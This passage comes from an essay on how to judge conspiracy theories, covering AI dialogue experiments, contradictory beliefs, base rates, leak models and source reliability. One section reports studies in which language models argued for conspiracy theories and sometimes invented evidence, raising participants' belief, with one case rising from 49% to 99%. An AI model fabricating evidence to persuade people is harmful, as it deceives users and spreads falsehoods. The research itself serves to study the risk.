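Facts are also harder to supply soon after an event, when few are known. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Although almost nothing was publicly known about the motives of the gunman who shot at Trump, a dialogue with a language model lowered belief in participants' own theories by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, and by about 6 compared with a list of the known facts.

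In the Trump conversations, the AI used less factual argument than in dialogues about older theories. It spent more time stressing how little anyone knew, asking open questions and recommending reliable sources. Trust in the official explanation, which barely existed, did not rise significantly.

This result is harder to interpret than a drop in belief about the Moon landing. When a theory is well refuted, a lower rating is almost certainly more accurate, but a week after a shooting, nobody can check whether it is. Anyone certain of a particular plot that soon is surely overconfident, so some reduction in belief makes sense. But an AI with the same instructions would presumably also have talked people out of a suspicion that later proved correct.

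### AI can also argue for the conspiracy

If people respond to facts, they may also respond to claims that only look factual. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

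The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued in favour, but the two changes did not differ significantly in size. The ordinary version, with its safeguards, produced nearly identical results. Participants also rated the AI as making stronger arguments and providing more new information when it promoted the conspiracy.

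One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after the AI supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation in which the false claims were corrected.

Such corrections generally worked. In the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them and had it rebut its own false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended nearly 6 points below where it had started. This is somewhat reassuring, but these participants heard the correction at once and from the people who had arranged the deception, both of which are rare for people misled online.

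Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments also helped. Belief rose by only 4.6 points when the AI argued for a theory, and arguing against one stayed about as effective as before. In roughly 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, the AI did not, and it often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations.

When the AI followed instructions to keep to the truth, its persuasive effect fell by about a third, but it could still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Conspiracy literature often does the same. Many of its individual details are correct, so checking each one separately will not always expose a bad argument.

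The fourth experiment compared four newer models and gave them permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 argued for the conspiracy in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. How much an AI spreads false theories on request therefore depends heavily on how its developer built it.

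Arguing for the truth still had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. In the fourth, participants also drafted a social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to share it. The proportion willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it, but rose by no more than 9 points with any model after they heard the case in favour. People may be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they half believe in private.

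Because these participants began undecided, the results provide little evidence about how easily an AI could convert a firm sceptic. They do, however, affect how to interpret the earlier experiments. A believer who lowers their confidence after a dialogue is open to argument, but this does not show that they can tell a good argument from a bad one.

### Asking questions instead of supplying facts

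Street epistemology tries to change minds without offering evidence or counterarguments. The questioner asks why someone holds a belief and how reliable those reasons are. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot to do this in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*. They surveyed 2,036 Americans and gave the exercises on conspiracy theories to those who had rated one at 6 or more out of 10. Some talked to the chatbot, some wrote down their reasons for believing the theory, and others wrote down their reservations about it.

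Belief fell on average after all three exercises, with no significant difference between them. It fell about as much when another group wrote down their reservations about ordinary claims, such as the claim that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Reflection therefore seems to weaken beliefs in general, including some that may be true.

The average fall is hard to interpret because every group did some exercise. People chosen for giving a high rating tend to give a slightly lower one the next time, whatever happens in between. Without a group that only answered twice, nobody can say how much of the fall came from reflection.

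The exercises had no significant effect on the third of participants with the strongest conspiracy mentality. They also did not work on people who said it was "extremely important" to them that their view of the theory was accurate. This is surprising, because people who care about accuracy should be more willing to reconsider. Meyer and colleagues suspect that participants thought the question was asking how sure they were that they were right.

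That seems to conflict with the 2024 dialogues, which shifted the beliefs of even the most conspiracy-minded tenth of participants. The chatbot in those dialogues, unlike the street epistemologist, gave people new evidence, which may explain the difference. Somebody who has thought about a theory for years has probably already considered their own doubts, so asking about them again adds nothing, but a fact they have never heard might. No experiment has yet compared the two methods directly among committed believers, and the two studies measured commitment differently.

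### Do believers accept theories that contradict each other?

Another argument that believers ignore evidence is that they seem to ignore logic. In their 2012 survey, Michael Wood and colleagues found that people who agreed more strongly that Princess Diana was murdered also agreed more strongly that she faked her own death. They found the same pattern with the two theories about bin Laden. Many researchers took this to mean that conspiracy believers accept blatant contradictions.

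The finding was a correlation, which measures whether people who give one statement a higher rating also tend to give the other a higher rating. It can be positive even when nobody believes both statements. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 90 think Diana died in an ordinary car accident and give both the murder theory and the faked-death theory the lowest rating, 1 out of 5. The other ten suspect murder and rate it 4, but they doubt that she faked her death and rate that 2. The correlation across the group is perfect, although nobody in it thinks she is both dead and alive.

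van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, showed that something like this was happening. They asked 7,641 adults in three countries about conflicting theories and also whether they accepted the official account. The overall correlation was 0.40. Among people who accepted the official account it was 0.43, but among people who rejected it the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. It was more clearly negative, at −0.25, when one theory had somebody dead and the other had them alive. The original correlation came mostly from people who believed neither theory.

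This rules out the correlation as evidence, but it doesn't show how many people hold conflicting beliefs. Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky (2026), in *Still very much dead and alive*, tried to count them, using data on 8,590 people from eight earlier studies, including van Prooijen's. They converted each rating into a probability between 0 and 1. If two theories can't both be true, their probabilities should add up to no more than 1, so they called any pair of answers with a higher total incoherent.

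By this measure, 58% of people above the midpoint for conspiracism were incoherent on at least one pair of theories, compared with 11% of those below it. Conspiracism here meant conspiracy mentality or, in van Prooijen's studies, the share of official accounts a person rejected. In a statistical model, the estimated chance of incoherence was 91% for the strongest believers and 3% for the weakest. Yet fewer than 3% of van Prooijen's participants, on average, had endorsed both of two conflicting theories.

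Both figures can be right because they measure different things. Van Prooijen's figure leaves out someone who agrees that Diana was murdered (4 out of 5) and neither agrees nor disagrees that she faked her death (3 out of 5), since that person agrees with only one theory. Miani and colleagues convert the answers to 0.75 and 0.5 and count the person as incoherent because the total, 1.25, is more than 1. The person is too confident overall, but it would be an exaggeration to say they believe Diana is both dead and alive.

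The headline figure also counts anyone who agreed with both claims in just one pair, and some participants rated eight pairs. For particular events, the rate among people who rejected the official account averaged 28% and ranged from 6% to 67%. Some of the pairs were not strict contradictions. One paired the claim that drug companies are withholding a cure for cancer with the claim that they are obstructing the search for one, and van Prooijen and colleagues acknowledge that both could be true of different types of cancer.

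There is also a built-in bias, because someone who gives both theories a low rating cannot exceed the limit. Miani and colleagues addressed this in a new experiment by asking 469 people to give explicit probabilities for explanations of invented events. Some of the explanations were paired as a claim and its denial, such as that a missing girl's father had secretly been holding her and that he had not. Those two probabilities must add up to exactly 100%, whatever a person believes.

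People with a stronger conspiracy mentality broke this rule more often, even when the claim concerned an accident. They also broke it more often when judging two rival plots, but not when judging two rival accidents. Miani and colleagues conclude that such people are less careful about probabilities in general, and that their suspicion also raises their ratings of any proposed plot.

The conclusion is plausible, but the materials had a flaw. Participants who read about the missing young skier might have to judge whether she fell from a cliff or was caught in an avalanche, yet both could be true, since an avalanche can carry a child over a cliff. Insincere answers are another possible problem. Williams, Marques and colleagues (2026), in *Do you really believe that?*, note evidence that some people who endorse conspiracy theories in surveys do not mean it. Miani and colleagues showed that random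 answering could not explain their results, but this does not rule out people who agreed with every outrageous statement as a joke, because their answers would not be random.

van Prooijen (2026), in *The Psychology of Conspiracy Beliefs*, an interview, disputes the new numbers. He says he has a paper under review showing that they are "wildly exaggerated" and that believing contradictory theories is "extremely rare". That may well be true of people who firmly believe both, and the 2023 data already pointed that way. It would not show that believers' probabilities add up.

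*Topic Modeling Reveals Distinct Interests within an Online Conspiracy Forum* reports that, in the 2012 survey, a general suspicion of a cover-up fully accounted for the correlation between belief in the two bin Laden theories. Refuting one theory might therefore leave believers with the same suspicion, which they could apply to the next event.

The dialogue experiments partly test whether discussing one theory with an AI makes people less suspicious about other events. In 2024, discussing one theory lowered belief in a list of 15 common theories by about 3 points, much less than it lowered belief in the theory discussed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found a gunman hiding on Trump's property. People who had earlier discussed the first attempt with the AI had about half the odds of saying that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. But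 when Costello and colleagues recontacted participants in the Kirk experiment after an attack on a church in Michigan, those who had discussed Kirk's death with the AI were just as suspicious about the new attack as the other participants.

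## Setting a starting probability

Believers may carry a general suspicion from one event to the next, and it acts as their starting probability for each new claim. A more careful starting probability is based on the exact claim, how often similar claims have been true, and how many people would have had to keep this one secret.

### Saying exactly what the claim is

"The city is lying about the water" could mean several things. The table separates them, with probabilities invented for illustration.

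| Version | What to expect if it is true | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| The water is contaminated, whatever the reason | Independent samples above the legal limit | 5% |
| It is contaminated because the water office neglected its tests | The same samples, plus gaps in the testing schedule | 3% |
| The office neglected its tests, then found out and hid the problem | The same gaps, plus records altered after the discovery | 0.8% |
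| Officials knew from the start, let it happen to save money and hid it | Warnings that predate the contamination, and a decision to ignore them | 0.2% |

The second and third versions each add a detail to the one above, and an added detail can only lower a probability or leave it unchanged. The chance that A and B are both true is the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A, and that second number can't be more than 1. Here, about a quarter of negligent offices hide what they find, so 3% falls to 0.8%. The deliberate version is an alternative to negligence, but it also implies contaminated water, so it can't be more probable than the 5% in the top row. The probabilities of the two versions with a cover-up add up to 1%, the prior in the first water example.

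Adding details to a story can't make it more probable, but people often think it does, because details make a story more convincing. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda to students as outspoken and concerned about social justice. Most of the students thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

Writing down what each version predicts shows which evidence can distinguish between them. A high reading from an independent laboratory supports all four versions about equally, so the deliberate version remains less likely than negligence by about the same factor. A memo warning officials before the contamination began would change how they rank.

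Without such a list, people can easily defend a weak version of a claim and then assert a strong one. Keeley finds it "not completely without plausibility" that federal agents bungled an operation against the Oklahoma City bombers and hid the blunder. Their bureau already had a reputation for incompetence, and law-enforcement agencies had covered up failures before. Other theorists suggested that people inside the government carried out the bombing to win support for stronger police powers. The case for bungling does not support this theory, and if anything, a reputation for blunders makes a flawless secret operation harder to believe.

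Critics make the opposite mistake when they refute the most extreme version of a claim and dismiss the milder ones too. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) imagines a modest version of the claim that climate change is a hoax, in which a few rich organisations reward pessimistic research and the scientific consensus becomes too gloomy without anyone faking data. Hagen is right that an argument against mass fraud would not refute this. But a person who falls back on this version is no longer claiming that climate change is a hoax, and the milder claim still needs evidence of its own.

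### Choosing a base rate

A base rate depends on the reference class, the set of similar cases that a person decides to count. Every claim belongs to many such sets, and the base rate can differ greatly between them.

A high prior is reasonable for the claim that several people secretly planned a terrorist attack. Boudry (2022) points out in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories* that most terrorist attacks, coups and political assassinations in the historical record were conspiracies. The prior should be lower for the claim that the government staged the attack and framed somebody else. According to Boudry, every recent terrorist attack or mass shooting has attracted this theory, often within hours, so most of these theories are false unless governments stage most attacks.

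Conspiracies therefore happen all the time, yet most circulating conspiracy theories are false. Both can be true because a single event can produce many accusations. In a 2013 Gallup poll that Boudry cites, 61% of Americans thought Lee Harvey Oswald had not acted alone in killing President Kennedy. Asked who else was behind it, 13% named the Mafia, 13% the federal government, 7% the CIA and 5% Cuba, while smaller groups named Lyndon Johnson, the Soviet Union and the Ku Klux Klan. Most of these answers are wrong even if there was a plot.

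Boudry also uses Bayes' rule to assess how strongly the mere existence of a conspiracy theory supports it. If people allege a plot after every major event, the allegation is about as likely without a plot as with one. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so it should barely change the prior. This seems right for assassinations and terrorist attacks, which millions of people discuss. It is less convincing for a town's water supply, since most water offices never face an accusation of fraud, so a specific complaint from an engineer is some evidence of it.

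The accusations people can count are also an unrepresentative sample. Dentith (2023) argues in *Some Conspiracy Theories* that the theories we know to be baseless are mostly ones that somebody investigated, and that we can't simply assume the unexamined ones are baseless too. Counting only what people call conspiracy theories will also miss many of the true ones, since Napolitano and Reuter found that their participants mostly stopped calling a claim a conspiracy theory once they learned it was true.

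It usually makes sense to choose the narrowest class with enough known cases to count, and to try more than one class. "Complaints of falsified tests by water engineers" is a much better class for the water claim than "conspiracy theories", although someone would have to find out how those complaints ended.

### What confirmed conspiracies have in common

Confirmed cases show what real plots have looked like, although they can't supply a base rate by themselves. Four of the best known are American, and Watergate is one of them. In MKUltra, the CIA gave LSD and other drugs to people without their knowledge. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis in Alabama, hid their diagnosis from them and withheld penicillin after it had become the standard cure. The big tobacco companies publicly disputed the dangers of smoking that their own scientists acknowledged.

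| Case | Years until exposure | Who took part | What exposed it | Had outsiders alleged it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watergate | About 2 | A few dozen White House and campaign staff | Arrests, press reports, Senate hearings and Nixon's tapes | Yes, within days |
| MKUltra | About 20 | CIA staff, plus outside researchers, many unaware of the CIA's role | Official inquiries in 1975, then surviving files found in 1977 | Hardly at all |
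| Tuskegee | 25, counting from 1947 | Part of the Public Health Service | Peter Buxtun, an employee who went to the press | Yes, with little effect |
| Tobacco | About 40 | Executives, lawyers and scientists at several companies | Leaked papers and lawsuits in the 1990s | Yes, for decades |

The cases vary too much in size and duration to support a rule that plots are always small or short, but they are more alike in how they came to light. In several of them somebody talked, as people often say would happen if a plot were real, but not much happened. Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded. According to Hagen, a group of Black professionals that included another Health Service employee sent an editorial about it to The New York Times and The Washington Post, with no result. The study was not fully secret either, since its researchers published their findings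 in medical journals.

The same thing happened with mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA). In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the agency access to vast amounts of data. The press reported it and Congress took an interest, but little followed. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also tried to raise the alarm. In 2013 Edward Snowden succeeded because he had documents. Nixon's tapes provided similar evidence in Watergate. A long absence of documents or recordings therefore counts more against a theory than a long absence of rumours.

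Most of these conspirators were also hiding something they did in their ordinary work, as the FBI was with COINTELPRO, rather than staging a public event. This is a reason, though not a strong one, to give a theory about hidden wrongdoing a higher prior than one about a faked attack. It is not strong because these cases are few and are well known partly for being shocking.

A list of proven conspiracies may omit real ones whose records were destroyed. In 1973 the CIA's director ordered the MKUltra files destroyed, and much of what the public knows about the programme comes from financial records that survived because they were stored elsewhere. Another programme may have left no such records. The list also omits every accusation that turned out to be false.

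Supporters of rejected scientific ideas use lists in the same way. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents drift, and most geologists disagreed until evidence from the sea floor persuaded them in the 1960s. In the early 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium caused most stomach ulcers, which doctors usually blamed on stress and acid. They won the Nobel Prize in 2005. But few people now remember the geologists who claimed that the continents fit together because the Earth had swelled. There were many more such failures, most of them by people who never became famous. Wegener's successors and the ulcer researchers also won with evidence that their opponents could check, without needing to assume that anybody had hidden it.

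### A good test can still be wrong most of the time

The reliability of a checklist based on features of confirmed cases depends heavily on the base rate. An accusation might pass such a checklist if the accused had a motive, had lied before and now faces an insider's complaint.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 accusations are true. The checklist flags 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones.

- It flags 18 of the 20 true accusations.
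- It also flags 196 of the 980 false ones.
- So 18 of the 214 flagged accusations are true, or about 8%.

That is four times the original 2%, so the checklist is useful. But someone who believed every accusation it flagged would be wrong more than nine times out of ten. If 200 of the 1,000 accusations had been true, the same checklist would have flagged 180 true ones and 160 false ones, so 53% of the flagged accusations would have been true.

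### How many people would have to keep quiet

Secrets are harder to keep when more people know them. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put a number on this. If N people know a secret and each has a chance p of exposing it in any given year, the chance L that it has leaked after t years is:

**L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])**

The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N people stay silent for a year, so the expression in square brackets is the chance of at least one leak in a year. Using that chance as a constant yearly rate, the full formula gives the probability of a leak within t years.

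To estimate p, Grimes used the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study and the FBI laboratory scandal that Whitehurst exposed. He assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of having leaked by the time it did. To be generous to the conspirators, he used the lowest estimate, PRISM's, which was about four in a million per person per year. He counted everyone who worked for NASA at its peak in 1965, 411,000 people, as part of a faked Moon landing. With those numbers, the chance of a leak reaches 95% in 3.68 years.

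The paper contained a mathematical error. In a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that as conspirators died, Grimes's curves showed a falling chance that the secret had already leaked. This is impossible because a leak can't be undone. Grimes (2016) fixed the error in *Correction* by adding up the changing yearly risk over time. The result for the Moon landing did not change because that calculation assumed a constant number of conspirators.

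Another flaw is that the square bracket can never exceed 1, so even a plot involving everyone on Earth would take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. Grimes (2021) reused the model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* but measured time in weeks. With that change, a plot among about 887,000 drug-company employees would reach a 95% chance of exposure in 45 weeks, whereas the yearly formula gives just over three years. A sound formula would give nearly the same answer either way. The yearly version makes huge plots look safer from exposure than it should, so this flaw doesn't favor Grimes's argument, but it is a reason not to take "3.68 years" literally.

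Hagen's objection to the headcount is more serious. Most NASA employees would not have needed to know about a faked Moon landing, and Hagen suggests that perhaps only a few hundred people could have exposed it. With 300 conspirators and Grimes's value of p, the chance of a leak between 1969 and 2026 is about 7%.

But the same objection applies to the way Grimes estimated p. For PRISM he counted all 30,000 NSA staff, most of whom presumably knew little about the programme. If only 300 did, each was 100 times as likely to expose it as he assumed. At that rate, a faked landing known to 300 people would have a 50% chance of leaking in any six-year period, and a more than 99% chance of having leaked by 2026. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on how many people knew about PRISM, which Grimes had no way to find out.

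Ross's *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2022) has the same problem. Ross uses Grimes's figures to calculate that a plot of 100 people has only about a 4% chance of being exposed within a century. But Grimes deliberately chose a low value of p, so 4% is better understood as a minimum than as an estimate.

A more serious problem is that Grimes fitted his model only to plots that were exposed. Nobody knows how many similar plots stayed hidden, and if there were many, the true leak rate is lower than any of his three cases suggests. Grimes acknowledges this possible bias and thinks his other cautious choices more than make up for it, but he has no data on hidden plots to show that they do. He also used only three cases, and the leak rate estimated from the FBI laboratory case is about 60 times the one from PRISM. Finally, the model assumes that any leak is enough to expose a plot, but Klein's leak was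 not enough.

I would not use the formula to calculate a prior, but its general idea is sound. It suggests asking how many people must have known the whole secret, and for how long. Ross shows that the answer varies greatly between theories. A plot to fake the Holocaust would have to include four governments that prosecuted Nazi leaders, as well as whoever forged the German documents and the mass graves. More than 50,000 people, mostly Jewish survivors, have also given recorded testimony. By contrast, one theory about Kennedy needs only a few CIA officers and Allen Dulles, a former CIA director who sat on the official commission of inquiry and could have steered it away from them. The size of that plot is no great objection to the theory, but it isn't evidence for the theory either.

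### When a small plot has to grow

A conspiracy theory that starts with a few suspects may come to include many more. Keeley describes how this could happen with the Oklahoma City bombing. At first, believers suspect only a few agents and their superiors of hiding their blunder. Then the FBI investigates and reports no such thing, so believers conclude that the FBI is also involved. They also suspect reporters, who they think must have found the evidence but never published it. Keeley's objection is that believers have to distrust more and more people and institutions, until they have little reason left to believe anything they haven't seen for themselves. He doesn't object to such theories on the grounds that they are impossible to refute.

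Each new accomplice is a further detail that lowers a theory's probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the original blunder happened and, if it did, a 20% chance that the FBI knowingly helped to hide it. The probability that both happened is then 2%. It falls further if the theory also requires the press to be in on it.

Ross replies that conspirators can fool investigators without recruiting them. The agents might have hidden their tracks well enough that an honest FBI investigation found nothing. This is a fair answer and adds no one to the conspiracy, but the theory must now also assume that the agents were good at covering up. Before accepting either explanation, a believer should ask what the FBI would have found if it had looked honestly.

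Boudry thinks a search for evidence of a real conspiracy would usually have found plenty. He starts from the philosopher David Lewis's observation that an event typically leaves many separate traces, any few of which are enough to reveal it. A burglar leaves footprints, fingerprints and skin, and wiping away one footprint doesn't remove the others. A plot involving several people over several months leaves far more. On the evening of September 11, 2001, the CIA's director could already tell the president that al-Qaeda was responsible, and investigators identified the hijackers within weeks. Preparing the Twin Towers for demolition would have taken weeks or months, but nobody has produced a document or a witness from that work.

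The argument works well against that theory. It is weaker against small plots, as Boudry partly accepts, because a few people who spoke only in private might leave little evidence. He also acknowledges that history books contain only the plots that left enough traces. He takes the kind of society into account too, since a dictatorship can silence witnesses more easily than a democracy with a free press.

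### What particularists and generalists get right

Philosophers disagree about whether conspiracy theories as a class should start with a low probability. Particularists, who want to judge each theory on its own evidence, say no. Charles Pigden, whom Boudry quotes, calls the general suspicion of such theories one of the most "dangerous and idiotic superstitions" in political culture. Basham, in *Conspiracy Theory Particularism, Both Moral and Epistemic, Versus Generalism*, complains that generalists, who hold the opposing view, tell people what to think before they have thought about it.

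Generalists usually defend the suspicion only for a narrower class of conspiracy theories. According to Dentith, a critic, Quassim Cassam's 2019 book is about what Cassam calls "Conspiracy Theories", with capital letters. These are speculative, amateurish theories that serve mainly as right-wing propaganda, and Cassam accepts that other theories about conspiracies can be well founded. Boudry likewise concedes that generalism is "just obviously false" if a conspiracy theory is simply any theory about a plot. Dentith replies to Cassam and several other recent generalists that some conspiracy theories have these faults, and that only an investigation can show which.

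Basham also claims that theories rarely last long without interesting evidence behind them. If that were true, an old theory would deserve a higher prior than a new one. Boudry's counterexample is the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forged document describing a supposed Jewish plan to rule the world. The Times exposed the forgery in 1921, but publishers still reprint it as genuine, so a theory's age should not raise its prior.

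Noordhof (2025), in *Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories*, takes a position between the two camps. He argues that certain kinds of theory, including those that contradict an official account with solid support from the relevant experts, face an initial hurdle that evidence can still overcome. Harris (2022), in *Some problems with particularism*, defends a similar suspicion of theories that oppose recognised authorities on a subject. In a 2026 conference talk, Dentith objects that if the suspicion held by generalists such as Harris is mild enough to be justified, it is too mild to support dismissing a theory without looking at it.

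Much of the dispute between particularists and generalists becomes simpler when it is stated in probabilities. Particularists can't rely on the evidence alone, because Bayes' rule also requires a prior probability. Generalists are therefore right that the kind of claim matters before anyone has examined its details. A theory should start with a very low probability if somebody would have invented it no matter what happened and it requires thousands of people to stay silent.

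But particularists are right that "conspiracy theories" is a poor reference class. It includes both Watergate and the flat Earth, and people tend to remove a theory from it once the theory is confirmed. Particularists are also right that a low prior doesn't refute a claim. A 2% prior is a good reason not to believe a claim yet, but strong evidence can overcome it. The Media files would have overcome almost any reasonable prior about FBI spying.

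Applying Noordhof's hurdle also requires care to avoid counting the same consideration twice. A person can include expert support for an official account in the prior or weigh it later as evidence, but not both. Similarly, if the base rate comes from large plots, it already reflects how hard they are to keep secret, so it shouldn't be lowered again for the number of people involved.

The prior will usually still be a range. One reference class might put the probability of the city's cover-up at 0.2% and another at 5%, with no good way to choose between them. A piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise those figures to about 2% and 34%, still far apart. Three independent pieces of that strength would raise them to about 67% and 98%, so the cover-up would be more likely than not from either starting point.

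## Weighing sources: reliability, independence and motive

Three pieces of evidence can move a prior that far only if each is as strong as it looks and none repeats another. Most evidence about an alleged plot is testimony from a source such as an engineer, an agency or a website. To assign that testimony a likelihood ratio, a listener has to ask how likely the source would be to say the same thing if it were false.

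### How much one report is worth

In 2003 the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of a source whose reliability the listener doesn't know. The psychologist Ulrike Hahn and colleagues have since compared it with rival models and tested it on people. With probability r, the source tracks the truth, so it says yes if the claim is true and no if it is false. Otherwise its answer has nothing to do with the truth, and it says yes with probability a. A true claim can get a yes from either kind of source, but a false claim can get one only from the unreliable kind:

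**likelihood ratio of a "yes" = [r + (1 − r) × a] ÷ [(1 − r) × a]**

Suppose the resident reads a stranger's post saying that the water office falsified its tests. She gives him an even chance of being reliable, and thinks an unreliable stranger would be as likely to affirm the claim as deny it. With r and a both at 0.5, the ratio is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3. If her prior was 1%, her updated probability is about 3%.

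The ratio can depend heavily on *a*. A website that finds a cover-up in almost every story might have an *a* of 0.9, which lowers the ratio to about 2. For a retired engineer who rarely accuses anyone, an *a* of 0.1 raises it to 11.

The report should also change her opinion of the stranger. The accusation was improbable to begin with, so it is much more likely to have come from an unreliable source than a reliable one. In the model, the chance that he is reliable falls from 50% to about 2%. People seem to reason roughly this way. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that what a message says affects how reliable people think its source is. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found that, as the model predicts, participants' trust in a source changed when it reported something unlikely.

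Judging a source by whether it agrees with you has limits, though. Hahn and colleagues simulated listeners who received ten reports from one source and adjusted their trust according to how well the reports fitted what they already believed. These listeners were hardly more accurate than those who never adjusted their trust. If they began by mildly trusting a source that always lied, they failed to detect the lying because the lies were consistent with one another. It is better to compare a source's past claims with what turned out to be true, when that is known.

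### Ten reports, or one report ten times

If nine more strangers independently made the same accusation, the ten ratios of 3 would multiply to about 59,000, raising the resident's probability from 1% to 99.8%. Her trust in each stranger would also rise, to about 67%, because ten unreliable people would rarely agree by chance. But if the nine had only copied the first, the ratio for all ten would still be 3, and her probability should stay at 3%.

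Sources are independent if they don't share a possible cause of error. Two engineers who have never met are not independent if they used the same faulty meter.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, used Bayes' rule to show why copies add nothing. Suppose X makes a claim and Y then agrees. The likelihood ratio for the two together is the ratio for X alone, multiplied by:

**P(Y agrees with X, if X is right) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if X is wrong)**

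If Y believes whatever X says, Y is certain to agree whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y accepts only 80% of X's claims, or 40%, as long as Y accepts true and false ones at the same rate. But suppose Y checks first, and accepts 90% of X's true claims and 30% of the false ones. Y's agreement is then three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it is further evidence for the claim even though Y got it from X. Similarly, a newspaper adds nothing by reprinting another paper's story, but can add a good deal if it first phones the engineer and asks to see the records.

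A reader can check whether reports are copies by tracing each one back to somebody who saw the event, took the measurement or holds the document. Identical phrases and shared mistakes suggest copying. In 2018 Jeffrey Harvey and colleagues looked at 45 blogs that denied climate science and found that about 80% of them cited a single blog, Polar Bear Science. Governments can also depend on a single source. In 2005 a presidential commission reported that American intelligence had based its claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories almost entirely on the false story of one informant, code-named Curveball.

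Readers can easily miss that several reports rely on the same source. According to UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022), Yale researchers found in 2019 that people believed one source repeated across many channels as readily as several independent sources, even right after saying that independent sources were more believable. However, Hugo Mercier and Helena Miton found in the same year that people did take dependence between sources into account, so the mistake is not universal.

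### Denials, admissions and motives

A denial is weak evidence of innocence when a guilty party would probably deny the charge too. Suppose a water office accused of falsifying its tests would deny it 95% of the time if guilty and practically always if innocent. The likelihood ratio of the denial is about 0.95, so someone who thought there was a 30% chance of falsification should lower that to about 29%.

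Now suppose the office admits it. In the example, a guilty office does this 5% of the time, while an innocent one might confess by mistake or under pressure 0.1% of the time. The admission is therefore 50 times as likely if the office is guilty, which raises the probability of guilt from 30% to about 96%.

However, the admission has to be against the speaker's interest. A former official with a book to sell may gain from confessing, as may a prisoner who wants a shorter sentence. An admission is also strong evidence only for what it admits. In March 1973 Nixon and his aides discussed releasing a partial account of Watergate, which one of them called a "modified limited hangout". Private messages, such as those scientists sent one another about the origin of COVID-19, can also be revealing, because the writers did not expect to have to defend them.

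People who speak against their own side benefit from a similar effect. Levy (2026), in *What should educators do about bad beliefs?*, cites evidence that partisans who break with their party's line, such as Republicans who accept climate science, are especially persuasive. Listeners may reason that the evidence must be strong if it overcame the speaker's loyalties. But some will decide that the speaker was never really on their side.

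Motives can distort an honest opinion as well as produce a lie. Goldman describes a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of the gap might come from companies choosing to study their most promising drugs. Either way, a favourable report from a company-sponsored study should persuade a reader less than an unfavourable one. Accusers have motives too, and somebody who sells an alternative remedy has a reason to say that doctors are hiding something.

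A motive makes a source more likely to make a statement even if it is false. This lowers the likelihood ratio towards 1, but it doesn't show that the statement is false.

### When the report is harder to believe than a trick

A report can be so astonishing that it mainly makes people doubt it. The physicist E. T. Jaynes explained why in *Queer uses for probability theory* (2012), a posthumously published book chapter. His example was an experiment in which Gloria Stewart tried to use telepathy to identify which of five cards another person was looking at. She was right in 9,410 of 37,100 trials, about 2,000 more than guessing would produce. The probability of doing so well by luck is far below one in a billion billion.

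Jaynes was still not persuaded, because someone might have cheated or recorded the guesses wrongly. Suppose a reader begins with a credence of one in a million in telepathy, and one in a thousand in some error or deception that would produce the same score. The result rules out luck and multiplies both credences by about 1,000, to about 0.1% for telepathy and 99.9% for error or deception.

Thousands more trials of the same kind would not help distinguish the two explanations, since both predict the same scores. The experimenters would need a procedure that made cheating or misrecording much harder. Jaynes's caution looks wise now, because in 1978 Betty Markwick showed that Samuel Soal, who ran the tests on Stewart, had manipulated the data in another famous telepathy series.

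The same reasoning applies to a leaked memo in which a mayor orders the poisoning of the town. Forged memos are much more common than mayors who order mass poisonings, so forgery is the better explanation until someone confirms where the memo came from. But an estimate of how likely deception is also needs evidence. A person who assumed that every embarrassing document was forged could have dismissed the Media files, just as a distrustful believer can keep a theory by dismissing records that show clean water.

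### Choosing between experts

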